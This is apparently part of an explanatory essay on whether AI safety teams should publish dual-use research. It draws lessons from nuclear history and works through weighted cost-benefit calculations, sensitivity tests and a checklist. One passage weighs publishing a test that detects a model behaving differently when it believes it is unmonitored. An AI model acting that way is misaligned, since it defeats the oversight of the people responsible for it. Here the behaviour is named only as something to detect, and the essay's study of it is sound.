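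Stimson's opinion of the Soviet system had not improved, but he had decided that Moscow would resent any demand for internal change, and that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious and speed up their own programme. In the terms of the race models, he worried more about enmity than about the lead. Whether the Soviets got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered less to him than whether they were willing partners when they did.

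He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States might also lock away the bombs it had, and the three countries would exchange the benefits of civilian atomic energy. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, his successor, Patterson, supported the plan and noted that it didn't include the secrets of producing the weapon. Patterson also reported that the best-qualified experts expected the Soviets to build a bomb within four to twenty years without help. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, led the opposition in the cabinet.

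Truman took the matter to the United Nations, although Stimson had warned that the Soviets wouldn't take a debate among many nations seriously. A committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drew up the American plan. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants thought inspection alone would fail while nations were rivals, and they wanted an international authority to take over every dangerous activity. In the report, Acheson (1946) explained to the secretary of state that the United States would disclose what it knew in stages.

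| Stage | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|
| United Nations debates the plan | Enough theory to judge whether the plan could work |
| Nations set up the authority | Most of the remaining science |
| The authority starts industrial production | Industrial know-how |
| The authority takes over research on explosives | How to build the bomb |

Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage of sharing might save as much as a year for a nation with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb in five years. It would save very little if the nation spread the work over a much longer period. In *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer (1946) and the other consultants accepted that a state acting in bad faith could use the information. They thought the United States had to take that risk, because nations could not agree to control something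 they didn't understand.

A rough calculation shows why a year of uplift might be worth risking. Suppose every year in which both countries have uncontrolled bombs is equally harmful. If the plan fails, disclosure adds one such year. If an agreement would prevent 40 of them, disclosure is worthwhile if it raises the chance of agreement by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The argument is weakest in assuming that disclosure would have raised that chance at all.

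The Soviet Union rejected the plan after Bernard Baruch, Truman's negotiator, had amended it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from the episode that even radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence. But support in Washington was not enough to secure Soviet agreement. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, before Stimson's September memorandum, and Soviet spies had already obtained much of the American design. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. No one can tell whether Stimson's direct approach would have worked, but the test supports the scientists who said that secrecy would gain only a few years.

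Congress, meanwhile, cut off sharing with almost everybody. Senator Brien McMahon's bill at first allowed some international exchange of scientific information. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the version Truman signed in August 1946 allowed the death penalty for passing on "restricted data", a term that covered civilian as well as military knowledge.

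Britain, which had helped develop the bomb, lost access along with the Soviet Union. In April 1946 Britain had proposed that cooperation continue. According to a US State Department account, the American members of the joint committee objected that the change would have to be reported under the United Nations Charter, which requires members to register their treaties. The UK Government's *What's the context?* (2022) reports that Prime Minister Clement Attlee had been pressing Truman for cooperation since August 1945 and had received little more than soothing replies.

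Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates the first British test to October 3, 1952, and the amendment that reopened cooperation to 1958. The McMahon Act was close to an equal-weight rule, since it treated an ally much like an adversary. It was simple to apply, and officials didn't have to decide whom to trust. But it made Britain spend years repeating work, and it didn't stop Britain or the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

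### Civilian help in exchange for restraint

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different arrangement, later known as Atoms for Peace. Under it, countries could have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, and an international agency would check that they complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957.

The bargain's weakness was that civilian and military programmes need many of the same skills and materials. India used American heavy water to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Political scientists, including Matthew Fuhrmann and Matthew Kroenig, have found that countries that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. This may partly reflect which countries asked for help, since a government that wants a bomb has an extra reason to want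 a reactor. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

Defenders of sharing point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, out of about 40 that could build them. After India's 1974 nuclear test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some governments to sign. Alliances and security guarantees also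 kept countries from building bombs, so the treaty was not the only cause.

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, formally models a version of this bargain in which the leading state shares discoveries in return for restraint. In the model, two states can fund AI research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. One discovery, which nobody can identify in advance, will be transformative AI, and the state that makes it gains a lasting advantage over the other.

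Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

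In one of the draft's examples, research has a 40% chance of success per period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Payoffs are measured in multiples of the cost of one period's research. Winning is worth 1 per period afterwards, and losing is worth −4.

| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
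| 2 discoveries | Accepts the deal | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Prefers to race | Race |

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares only when the laggard is moderately far behind, which they call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is very close thinks it can win, and a leader that is far ahead sees no reason to give anything away. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share at any distance.

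Publishing a paper that moves the laggard forward by one discovery would therefore make a deal possible if the laggard was three discoveries behind, but remove the basis for a deal if it was two behind.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing technology with it. The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the leader will eventually be far enough ahead to stop paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the money. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. *The IAEA Solution* also finds, using a model, that such sharing deals can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

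The deal depends on the leader being able to stop sharing, not on the leader trusting the laggard or thinking it careful. A reactor supplier can withhold fuel and spare parts from a country that breaks its promise, but an AI developer can't take back a published method.

### Locks for other countries' weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. The locks reduced the risk that a rogue officer, an allied government or a thief would set off a weapon.

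The United States also had an interest in Soviet weapons being locked, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviets to adopt something similar. Soviet engineers could learn very little about American warheads from hearing that such locks existed, and they could design their own. A detailed description would have been riskier, because it might have shown how to bypass a lock or disable the weapon.

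After the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans worried that Russia might lose control of warheads or the material inside them. The United States paid for secure containers, transport equipment and better storage, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material. They still kept their warhead designs secret from each other. This cooperation involved much more than a speech, and it took place when relations were unusually good.

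Relations between the United States and China didn't stay good enough for nuclear cooperation to last. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, recalls that both countries were eager to work together on nuclear science after the political opening of the early 1970s. Their laboratories began to cooperate on nuclear security in the 1990s, but the programme ended after American allegations of Chinese espionage. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official engagement. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear threats, brought experts together at the centre in July to keep some contact going.

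After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that militants might seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Officials had also debated sharing permissive action links, but decided that the law didn't allow it. Pakistan, for its part, suspected that these American locks might contain a hidden switch for turning its weapons off.

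In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares transfers of this kind and argues that their success depends heavily on how complex the safety technology is. Rivals can pass on a simple idea without much contact, but a complex system requires practical knowledge that people acquire by working together. Transferring it therefore takes sustained cooperation between scientists who trust one another, which also brings them closer to each other's secrets. This fits the contrast between McNaughton's speech and the laboratory work with Russia. But there are only a handful of such cases, and political relations changed along with the technology, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two.

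Better locks could also have led Pakistan to take more risks, another example of risk compensation. Pakistan was widely believed to store its warheads in parts, away from the missiles, which guards against theft and unauthorised use. Suppose the yearly chance of unauthorised use is 0.1% for weapons in storage, 2% for assembled weapons without locks and 0.4% for assembled weapons with them. Locks cut the risk from assembled weapons by 80%, but if having locks leads the army to assemble weapons it would otherwise have kept in parts, the risk from those weapons quadruples.

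### When safety information is worth more in careless hands

The nuclear disputes involved very different kinds of information, and how much one trusted the recipient mattered more for some than for others.

| Information | Main effect | What a distrusted state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per split | Shows that a chain reaction is plausible | Start a weapons programme |
| Carbon's low absorption | Makes a reactor easier to build | Produce plutonium sooner |
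| Civilian reactors and training | Supplies energy and expertise | Divert both to weapons |
| The idea of a coded lock | Prevents unauthorised use | Very little |
| The detailed design of a lock | Prevents unauthorised use | Learn about warheads or defeat the lock |

For the first three, it made sense to worry most about the least trusted recipient. The opposite is true of the idea of a lock, because a lock does the most good where unauthorised use is most likely and would do none for a state with perfect control over its weapons.

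The earlier figures for AI developers show the same thing. If a careful developer and a careless one both have frontier models capable of 100 units of harm, 20% of it might get past the careful developer's precautions and 80% past the careless one's. A safety method that halves these shares would then prevent 10 units of harm at the careful developer and 40 at the careless one.

If the same method also advances model capabilities by four months, and potential harm doubles every four months, the advance cancels the benefit of halving the share of harm that gets through. This is true for both careful and careless developers. A developer's caution changes the size of the effect, but whether the effect is good or bad depends on the method's balance between safety and capability.

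That holds only if both developers use the safety part. If there is a 25% chance that the careless one does, its expected saving falls from 40 units to 10, and about three weeks of uplift would cancel it. So the careless recipient's attitude matters mainly when it can take the capability without the safety part. A warhead lock is hard to misuse this way because all it does is lock. The safety team's truthfulness method is easier to misuse because it also provides a capability that the recipient could use on its own.

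A team therefore doesn't need to worry much about careless developers reading its paper if the paper only describes a test or an idea for a safeguard. It has more reason to worry if using the safeguard requires details of how the team's best models work, or if a developer that adopts the safeguard is likely to release something it would otherwise have held back.

### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear cases make secrecy look easier than it would be in AI. In 1939 only two groups in the world were measuring the neutrons from fission, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office. Even so, one refusal defeated the plan. Thousands of people in many countries now do AI research, and anyone can post a paper online without a journal. A modern version of Breit's committee would need the cooperation of competing companies and of universities that have no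 wartime reason to give it.

Materials also limited what a state could do with nuclear knowledge. Building a bomb took uranium and enormous factories as well as theory, so a leak rarely led to a bomb quickly. Oppenheimer and the other consultants expected the American advantage to depend more and more on "material things" and less on other countries' ignorance. Computing power similarly limits developers that train large models, but it limits people who download a finished model much less.

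States controlled nuclear weapons almost from the beginning, and a government can sign a treaty, admit inspectors and lose its supplies if it cheats. An AI company that reads a rival's paper has promised nothing, and its government may be unable to make promises on its behalf or may not know what the company is doing. Stafford and Trager's deal would require governments that can direct what their companies research and share, and the safety team can't arrange that by itself.

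Because few states have nuclear weapons, officials could study Soviet or Pakistani weapons for years and design an offer for one government. An AI team that publishes its research can't choose who receives it, so the nuclear record is a better guide to private sharing with a named developer than to open publication.

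## Combining the weights in a worked decision

The safety team from the opening case still has to decide whether to publish its method, which makes models more truthful and reduces the cost of one stage of training. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real team would replace them with its own estimates.

In this version, the team's employer is neither the leader nor its nearest rival. Publication benefits four other developers but not the employer, which already has the method.

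| Developer | Uplift in months | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.1 | Probably has something similar |
| Close rival | 0.3 | Less likely to have it |
| Closed follower | 1.0 | Almost certainly lacks it |
| Open-weight follower | 1.0 | Almost certainly lacks it |

The earlier estimate of 0.6 months for a follower covered only the cheaper training, but these followers also use the method to train other behaviours. The leader's 0.1 months is about three days, which is a lot for one paper. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guesses that AI timelines would have been only one to four weeks longer if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

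One unit of harm is the direct harm from a month of uplift to the leader. The safety benefit of publishing is 2.5 units, mostly because other companies' models would invent fewer facts, and partly because outside researchers would build on the method.

### Equal weights

If every developer has a weight of 1, the harm is just the total uplift:

0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.4

The benefit is 2.5, so publishing comes out ahead by 0.1.

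*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes Paul Christiano's similar calculation for safety research as a whole. Christiano guessed that there are 1–10% as many existential safety researchers as AI researchers in total, and that safety researchers who ignore spillovers advance capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on them directly. He assumed that a month of faster capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplying the three figures puts the harm at 1–10% of the benefit.

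For the team's paper, the harm is 96% of the benefit. Christiano was describing typical safety research, but this method is unusual because it also makes training cheaper. His calculation also treats a month of capability progress as equally harmful whoever makes it, so it doesn't account for who receives the uplift.

### Weights for caution and distance

The team now gives each developer a caution multiplier, which compares the share of potential harm that gets past its precautions with the leader's share. In this example, 20% gets past the leader's precautions, 24% past the close rival's, 40% past the closed follower's and 60% past the open-weight follower's. The open-weight follower's share includes harm done by people who download its models. A real team would get these shares from its caution ratings.

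Both followers are four months behind the frontier. If potential harm doubles every four months, as in the earlier examples, this lag halves their weights.

| Developer | Uplift | Caution multiplier | Distance discount | Weight | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Close rival | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Closed follower | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Open-weight follower | 1.0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
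| Total | 2.4 | | | | 2.96 |

The close rival gains 0.2 months more than the leader, so the lead shrinks by 0.2 months. The race models give different estimates of how much harm this does, and the team settles on a modest 0.5 units per month of lead lost. That adds 0.1 to the harm, for a total of 3.06. The harm now exceeds the benefit by 0.56, so the team should withhold the paper.

The closed follower has the same weight as under equal weighting, because its distance behind the leader offsets its carelessness. The total is 0.66 higher than before, with 0.5 coming from the open-weight follower, 0.1 from the narrower lead, and 0.06 from the close rival's slightly weaker precautions. Someone who gave every developer a weight of 1 but also counted the effect on the lead would get exactly 2.5, a tie.

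The earlier comparison of a closed and an open-weight follower provides a rough check. It gave them weights of 2.6 and 6.1, compared with 3.8 for a careful developer at the frontier. In the units used here, the followers' weights are 0.7 and 1.6. With those weights, the net harm falls to 0.36, so the team should still withhold the paper.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose leaders are no more careful than anyone else. The caution multipliers all become 1, and only the distance discounts remain:

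0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5

Publishing then comes out one unit ahead, so the case for withholding this paper depends entirely on the followers being less careful than the leader.

The team could instead keep its caution multipliers and give followers credit for acting as a check on the leader's power. At 0.3 units per month of uplift, the credit for the two followers totals 0.6, which lowers the net harm from 0.56 to −0.04 and makes publishing very slightly better than withholding. By the earlier estimate of this credit, 0.3 is about right if only one other company could resist the leader. If three could, the credit would be a little over 0.1 per month, the net harm would be 0.32, and the team should still withhold the paper.

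A quicker test of the result is to find how far each input would have to move to change the decision. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calls this the input's switching value. In its example, a government project with an initial cost of £2 million stops being worthwhile if that cost rises above about £2.58 million. The table below gives switching values for the team's decision to withhold, with the other inputs held constant.

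| Input | Value used | Value at which publishing draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit | 2.5 | 3.06 |
| Uplift to each follower | 1.0 months | 0.78 months |
| Both followers' distance from the frontier | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| Open-weight follower's caution multiplier | 3 | 1.9 |
| Closed follower's caution multiplier | 2 | 0.9 |
| Credit per month of uplift to a follower | 0 | 0.28 |
| Harm per month of lead lost | 0.5 | −2.3 |

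Two of these switching values are well within the range of existing estimates. The earlier estimate of a follower's uplift, 0.6 months, is below 0.78, so a team that used it would publish. Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking run from four to seven months, and publishing is the better choice if both followers are more than five and a half months behind.

Other inputs matter much less. The closed follower's caution would change the decision by itself only if that follower were more careful than the leader. The effect of narrowing the lead would change it only if narrowing the lead did a great deal of good, which is hard to believe of a single paper even under the race models that favour helping a follower. The team can therefore stop arguing about race models and spend its time finding out how far behind the followers are and what they could do with the method.

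Testing one input at a time can make a decision look more secure than it is. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls this the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis and gives a geometric proof that it is inefficient. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues argue in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that analysts should vary the uncertain inputs across their whole range.

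In the team's example, withholding is still ahead by 0.26 if the safety benefit is 12% higher than assumed, at 2.8, and by the same margin if each follower's uplift is instead 12% lower, at 0.88 months. If both are true, publishing is ahead by 0.04.

Nobody can estimate inputs like these to within 12%. The margins of 0.1 for publishing, 0.56 for withholding and 0.04 for publishing are all smaller than the likely error, so the team shouldn't treat any of them as decisive. The choice between equal weights and caution weights changed the answer only because the harm and the benefit were already close. Publishing would have been ahead in every version so far if the benefit had been 4, and withholding if it had been 1.

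### What to do when the answer is close

Unlike a decision to withhold a paper, publication can't be reversed, a point that *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* makes about insights put on the internet. When the weighted sum is close to zero, this is a reason to wait, particularly if better evidence is coming, such as an outside test of the open-weight follower's next model. Waiting also has a downside, because other companies' models keep producing made-up facts in the meantime.

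The team also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. If it could publish the truthfulness part alone, every developer might get a quarter of the uplift. The benefit would also fall, say to 1.8, because some companies would adopt the method only for the savings. Or the team could share the whole method privately with the leader and the close rival, for a benefit of 0.9.

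| Choice | Harm | Benefit | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 3.06 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Publish only the truthfulness part | 0.77 | 1.8 | −1.03 |
| Share everything with the leader and close rival | 0.56 | 0.9 | −0.34 |

Publishing only the truthfulness part is the best choice here by a wide margin, and would still be worthwhile if it did twice as much harm as expected. But it isn't always possible to separate that part from the rest. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the same probes identify false claims and allow the rewards to be computed with little compute, so describing one use would reveal most of the other.

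Before publishing on a narrow margin, the team should also ask whether other groups have found the method and kept quiet. Suppose five teams have the method, publishing it would be harmful, and each team has an independent 30% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 83%. The team that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

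*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the general lesson that people should avoid acting alone in such cases. It notes that Bostrom and his co-authors, who wrote the standard paper on the problem, conceded that history doesn't clearly support that lesson. AI companies also keep methods secret to make money, so their silence is only weak evidence that publication would be dangerous.

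### A safety test and an interpretability tool

Now suppose the team has a new test for whether a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. The test doesn't make models cheaper or more capable. The leader and the close rival gain nothing, and the followers gain perhaps 0.05 months each from what the paper reveals about training. With the same weights as before, their gains do about 0.13 units of harm. If the test prevents 0.5 units of harm, the followers' weights would have to be about four times as high to change the decision, so there is no point in refining them.

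The team should allow for risk compensation when it estimates the benefit, since a company whose model passes the test might release it less cautiously.

An interpretability tool is a harder case because people can use it to improve a model as well as to inspect it. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sustained study of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate different parts of a text, has led to many fundamental improvements. Companies with more staff and computing power can probably get more out of such a tool, so suppose the leader and the close rival each gain 0.3 months and the two followers each gain 0.2.

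Switching from equal weights to caution weights raises the direct harm from 1.0 to 1.16 and leaves the lead unchanged. If the benefit is 2.0, the team should publish with either set of weights. The switch makes little difference because the careless developers gain less than the careful ones.

The answer could change if the tool were much better. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* imagined a tool that could explain every part of a network in easily understood terms, and asked whether people would publish it or keep it private for a while. Another replied that the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up further work, and that this reason hardly applies once a tool has solved the problem.

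Suppose that in the example, 1.5 units of the benefit come from further research and 0.5 from people using the tool to make their models safer. A complete tool might be five times as useful for both safety and capability, but it would leave little research to speed up. The benefit would then be 2.5 and the harm 5.8, or 5.0 with equal weights, so the team should keep the tool from general release under either weighting. It could still give the tool to safety researchers at a few companies. Someone who expected open access to prevent more than 5.8 units of harm would disagree with withholding it, and rating developers' caution would not settle that disagreement.

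### Common errors

Some mistakes push a team towards publishing and others towards withholding. The last column below applies each mistake to the opening case, where the correct net harm is 0.56 unless the table gives another figure.

| Error | Direction | In the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting low caution twice | Towards withholding | Net harm appears to be 1.31 |
| Using nationality for caution | Either | Net harm appears to be 0.06 |
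| Ignoring how uplift to the leader reaches others | Towards publishing | The true figure is 0.68 |
| False precision | Towards whichever side is slightly ahead | A margin of 0.04 settles the decision |
| Judging rivals careless because they are rivals | Towards withholding | The true figure is −0.27 |

Double counting is easy with open-weight developers. The open-weight follower's multiplier of 3 already reflects that the developer can't monitor people who download its models. A team that raises the multiplier to 4.5 for the same reason overstates the harm by 0.75 units.

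The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* suggests that if people can't score an option on one criterion without saying that "it depends on" another, the two criteria probably overlap. But carelessness can legitimately affect more than one part of the sum. For example, a careless follower may do more damage with its uplift and also be less likely to adopt the safety method, and those are separate effects.

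If the closed follower were a careless American company, a team that judged caution by nationality would wrongly treat it as being as careful as the leader. That would halve its weight and remove most of the case for withholding. Wrongly treating a fairly careful Chinese company as reckless would push the team towards withholding. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

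Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds a similar pattern in what companies disclose. American companies score higher on average but also include the lowest scorers. Open-weight developers score higher than closed ones, but the index measures transparency, so this isn't evidence that they are more careful.

The third error is treating uplift to the leader as harmless. That uplift brings dangerous capabilities forward for everybody, and some of the leader's extra progress later reaches the followers. At the diffusion rate Gan assumes, about 47% of it would reach them within six months. The leader's 0.1 months would give each follower nearly 0.05 months more, which adds 0.12 units of harm and more than doubles the leader's contribution to the total. Gan's rate is an assumption too, but leaving out this effect amounts to assuming a rate of zero.

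The British guidance also contains a good example of false precision. It scores four imaginary options for boosting innovation in manufacturing, and the best gets 85 points against 78.5 for the runner-up. When the analysts change the weights by at most ten percentage points each, the runner-up leads by half a point. A team can avoid this error by reporting its result as a range and listing the inputs that would change the decision.

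People who work for a leading company have a commercial reason to think their rivals careless, and they know much more about their own company's precautions. If they overstate both followers' multipliers by 50%, the true values are about 1.3 and 2, and the paper they withheld would have done more good than harm. They may also judge their own company by what its leaders promise. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were an "unreliable proxy" for practice. The team should ask people outside the company to set the multipliers, without telling them which values would favour publication.

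### A checklist, and when to use it

1. List the developers likely to use the paper and estimate each one's uplift in months.
2. Estimate the safety benefit, counting only what recipients are likely to adopt.
3. Calculate the harm twice, first treating every developer as being as careful as the leader, and then treating every follower as being as careless as the worst one. Include the distance discounts and the effect on the lead both times.
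4. If the benefit is above both totals or below both, make the decision and stop.
5. Otherwise, rate the developers whose weights could change the answer, with help from outsiders.
6. Add any credit for checks on the leader's power.
7. Find the switching values, then change several inputs together.
8. If the result is still close, look for a safer way to release part of the work, and delay the rest until there is better evidence.

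Steps 3 and 4 show when weighting is worth the effort. A team should rate developers' caution only if the safety benefit lies between the two totals. In the opening case, the totals are 1.5 and 3.56, and the benefit of 2.5 falls between them. For the safety test, the totals are 0.05 and 0.15, both below the benefit of 0.5. For the first interpretability tool, they are 0.8 and 1.26, both below the benefit of 2.0. The team could decide the last two cases in a few minutes without rating any developers.

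Researchers new to the field can usually skip the calculation. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* originally urged people to use Christiano's calculation before publishing and to be careful about whom they showed their work. Its author later added a note agreeing with Neel Nanda that newcomers worry too much. The author had been too new to judge which research was dangerous, and had made less progress because they were determined never to advance capabilities in any way. This reason for skipping the calculation doesn't apply to an experienced team with a method that cuts other companies' training costs.
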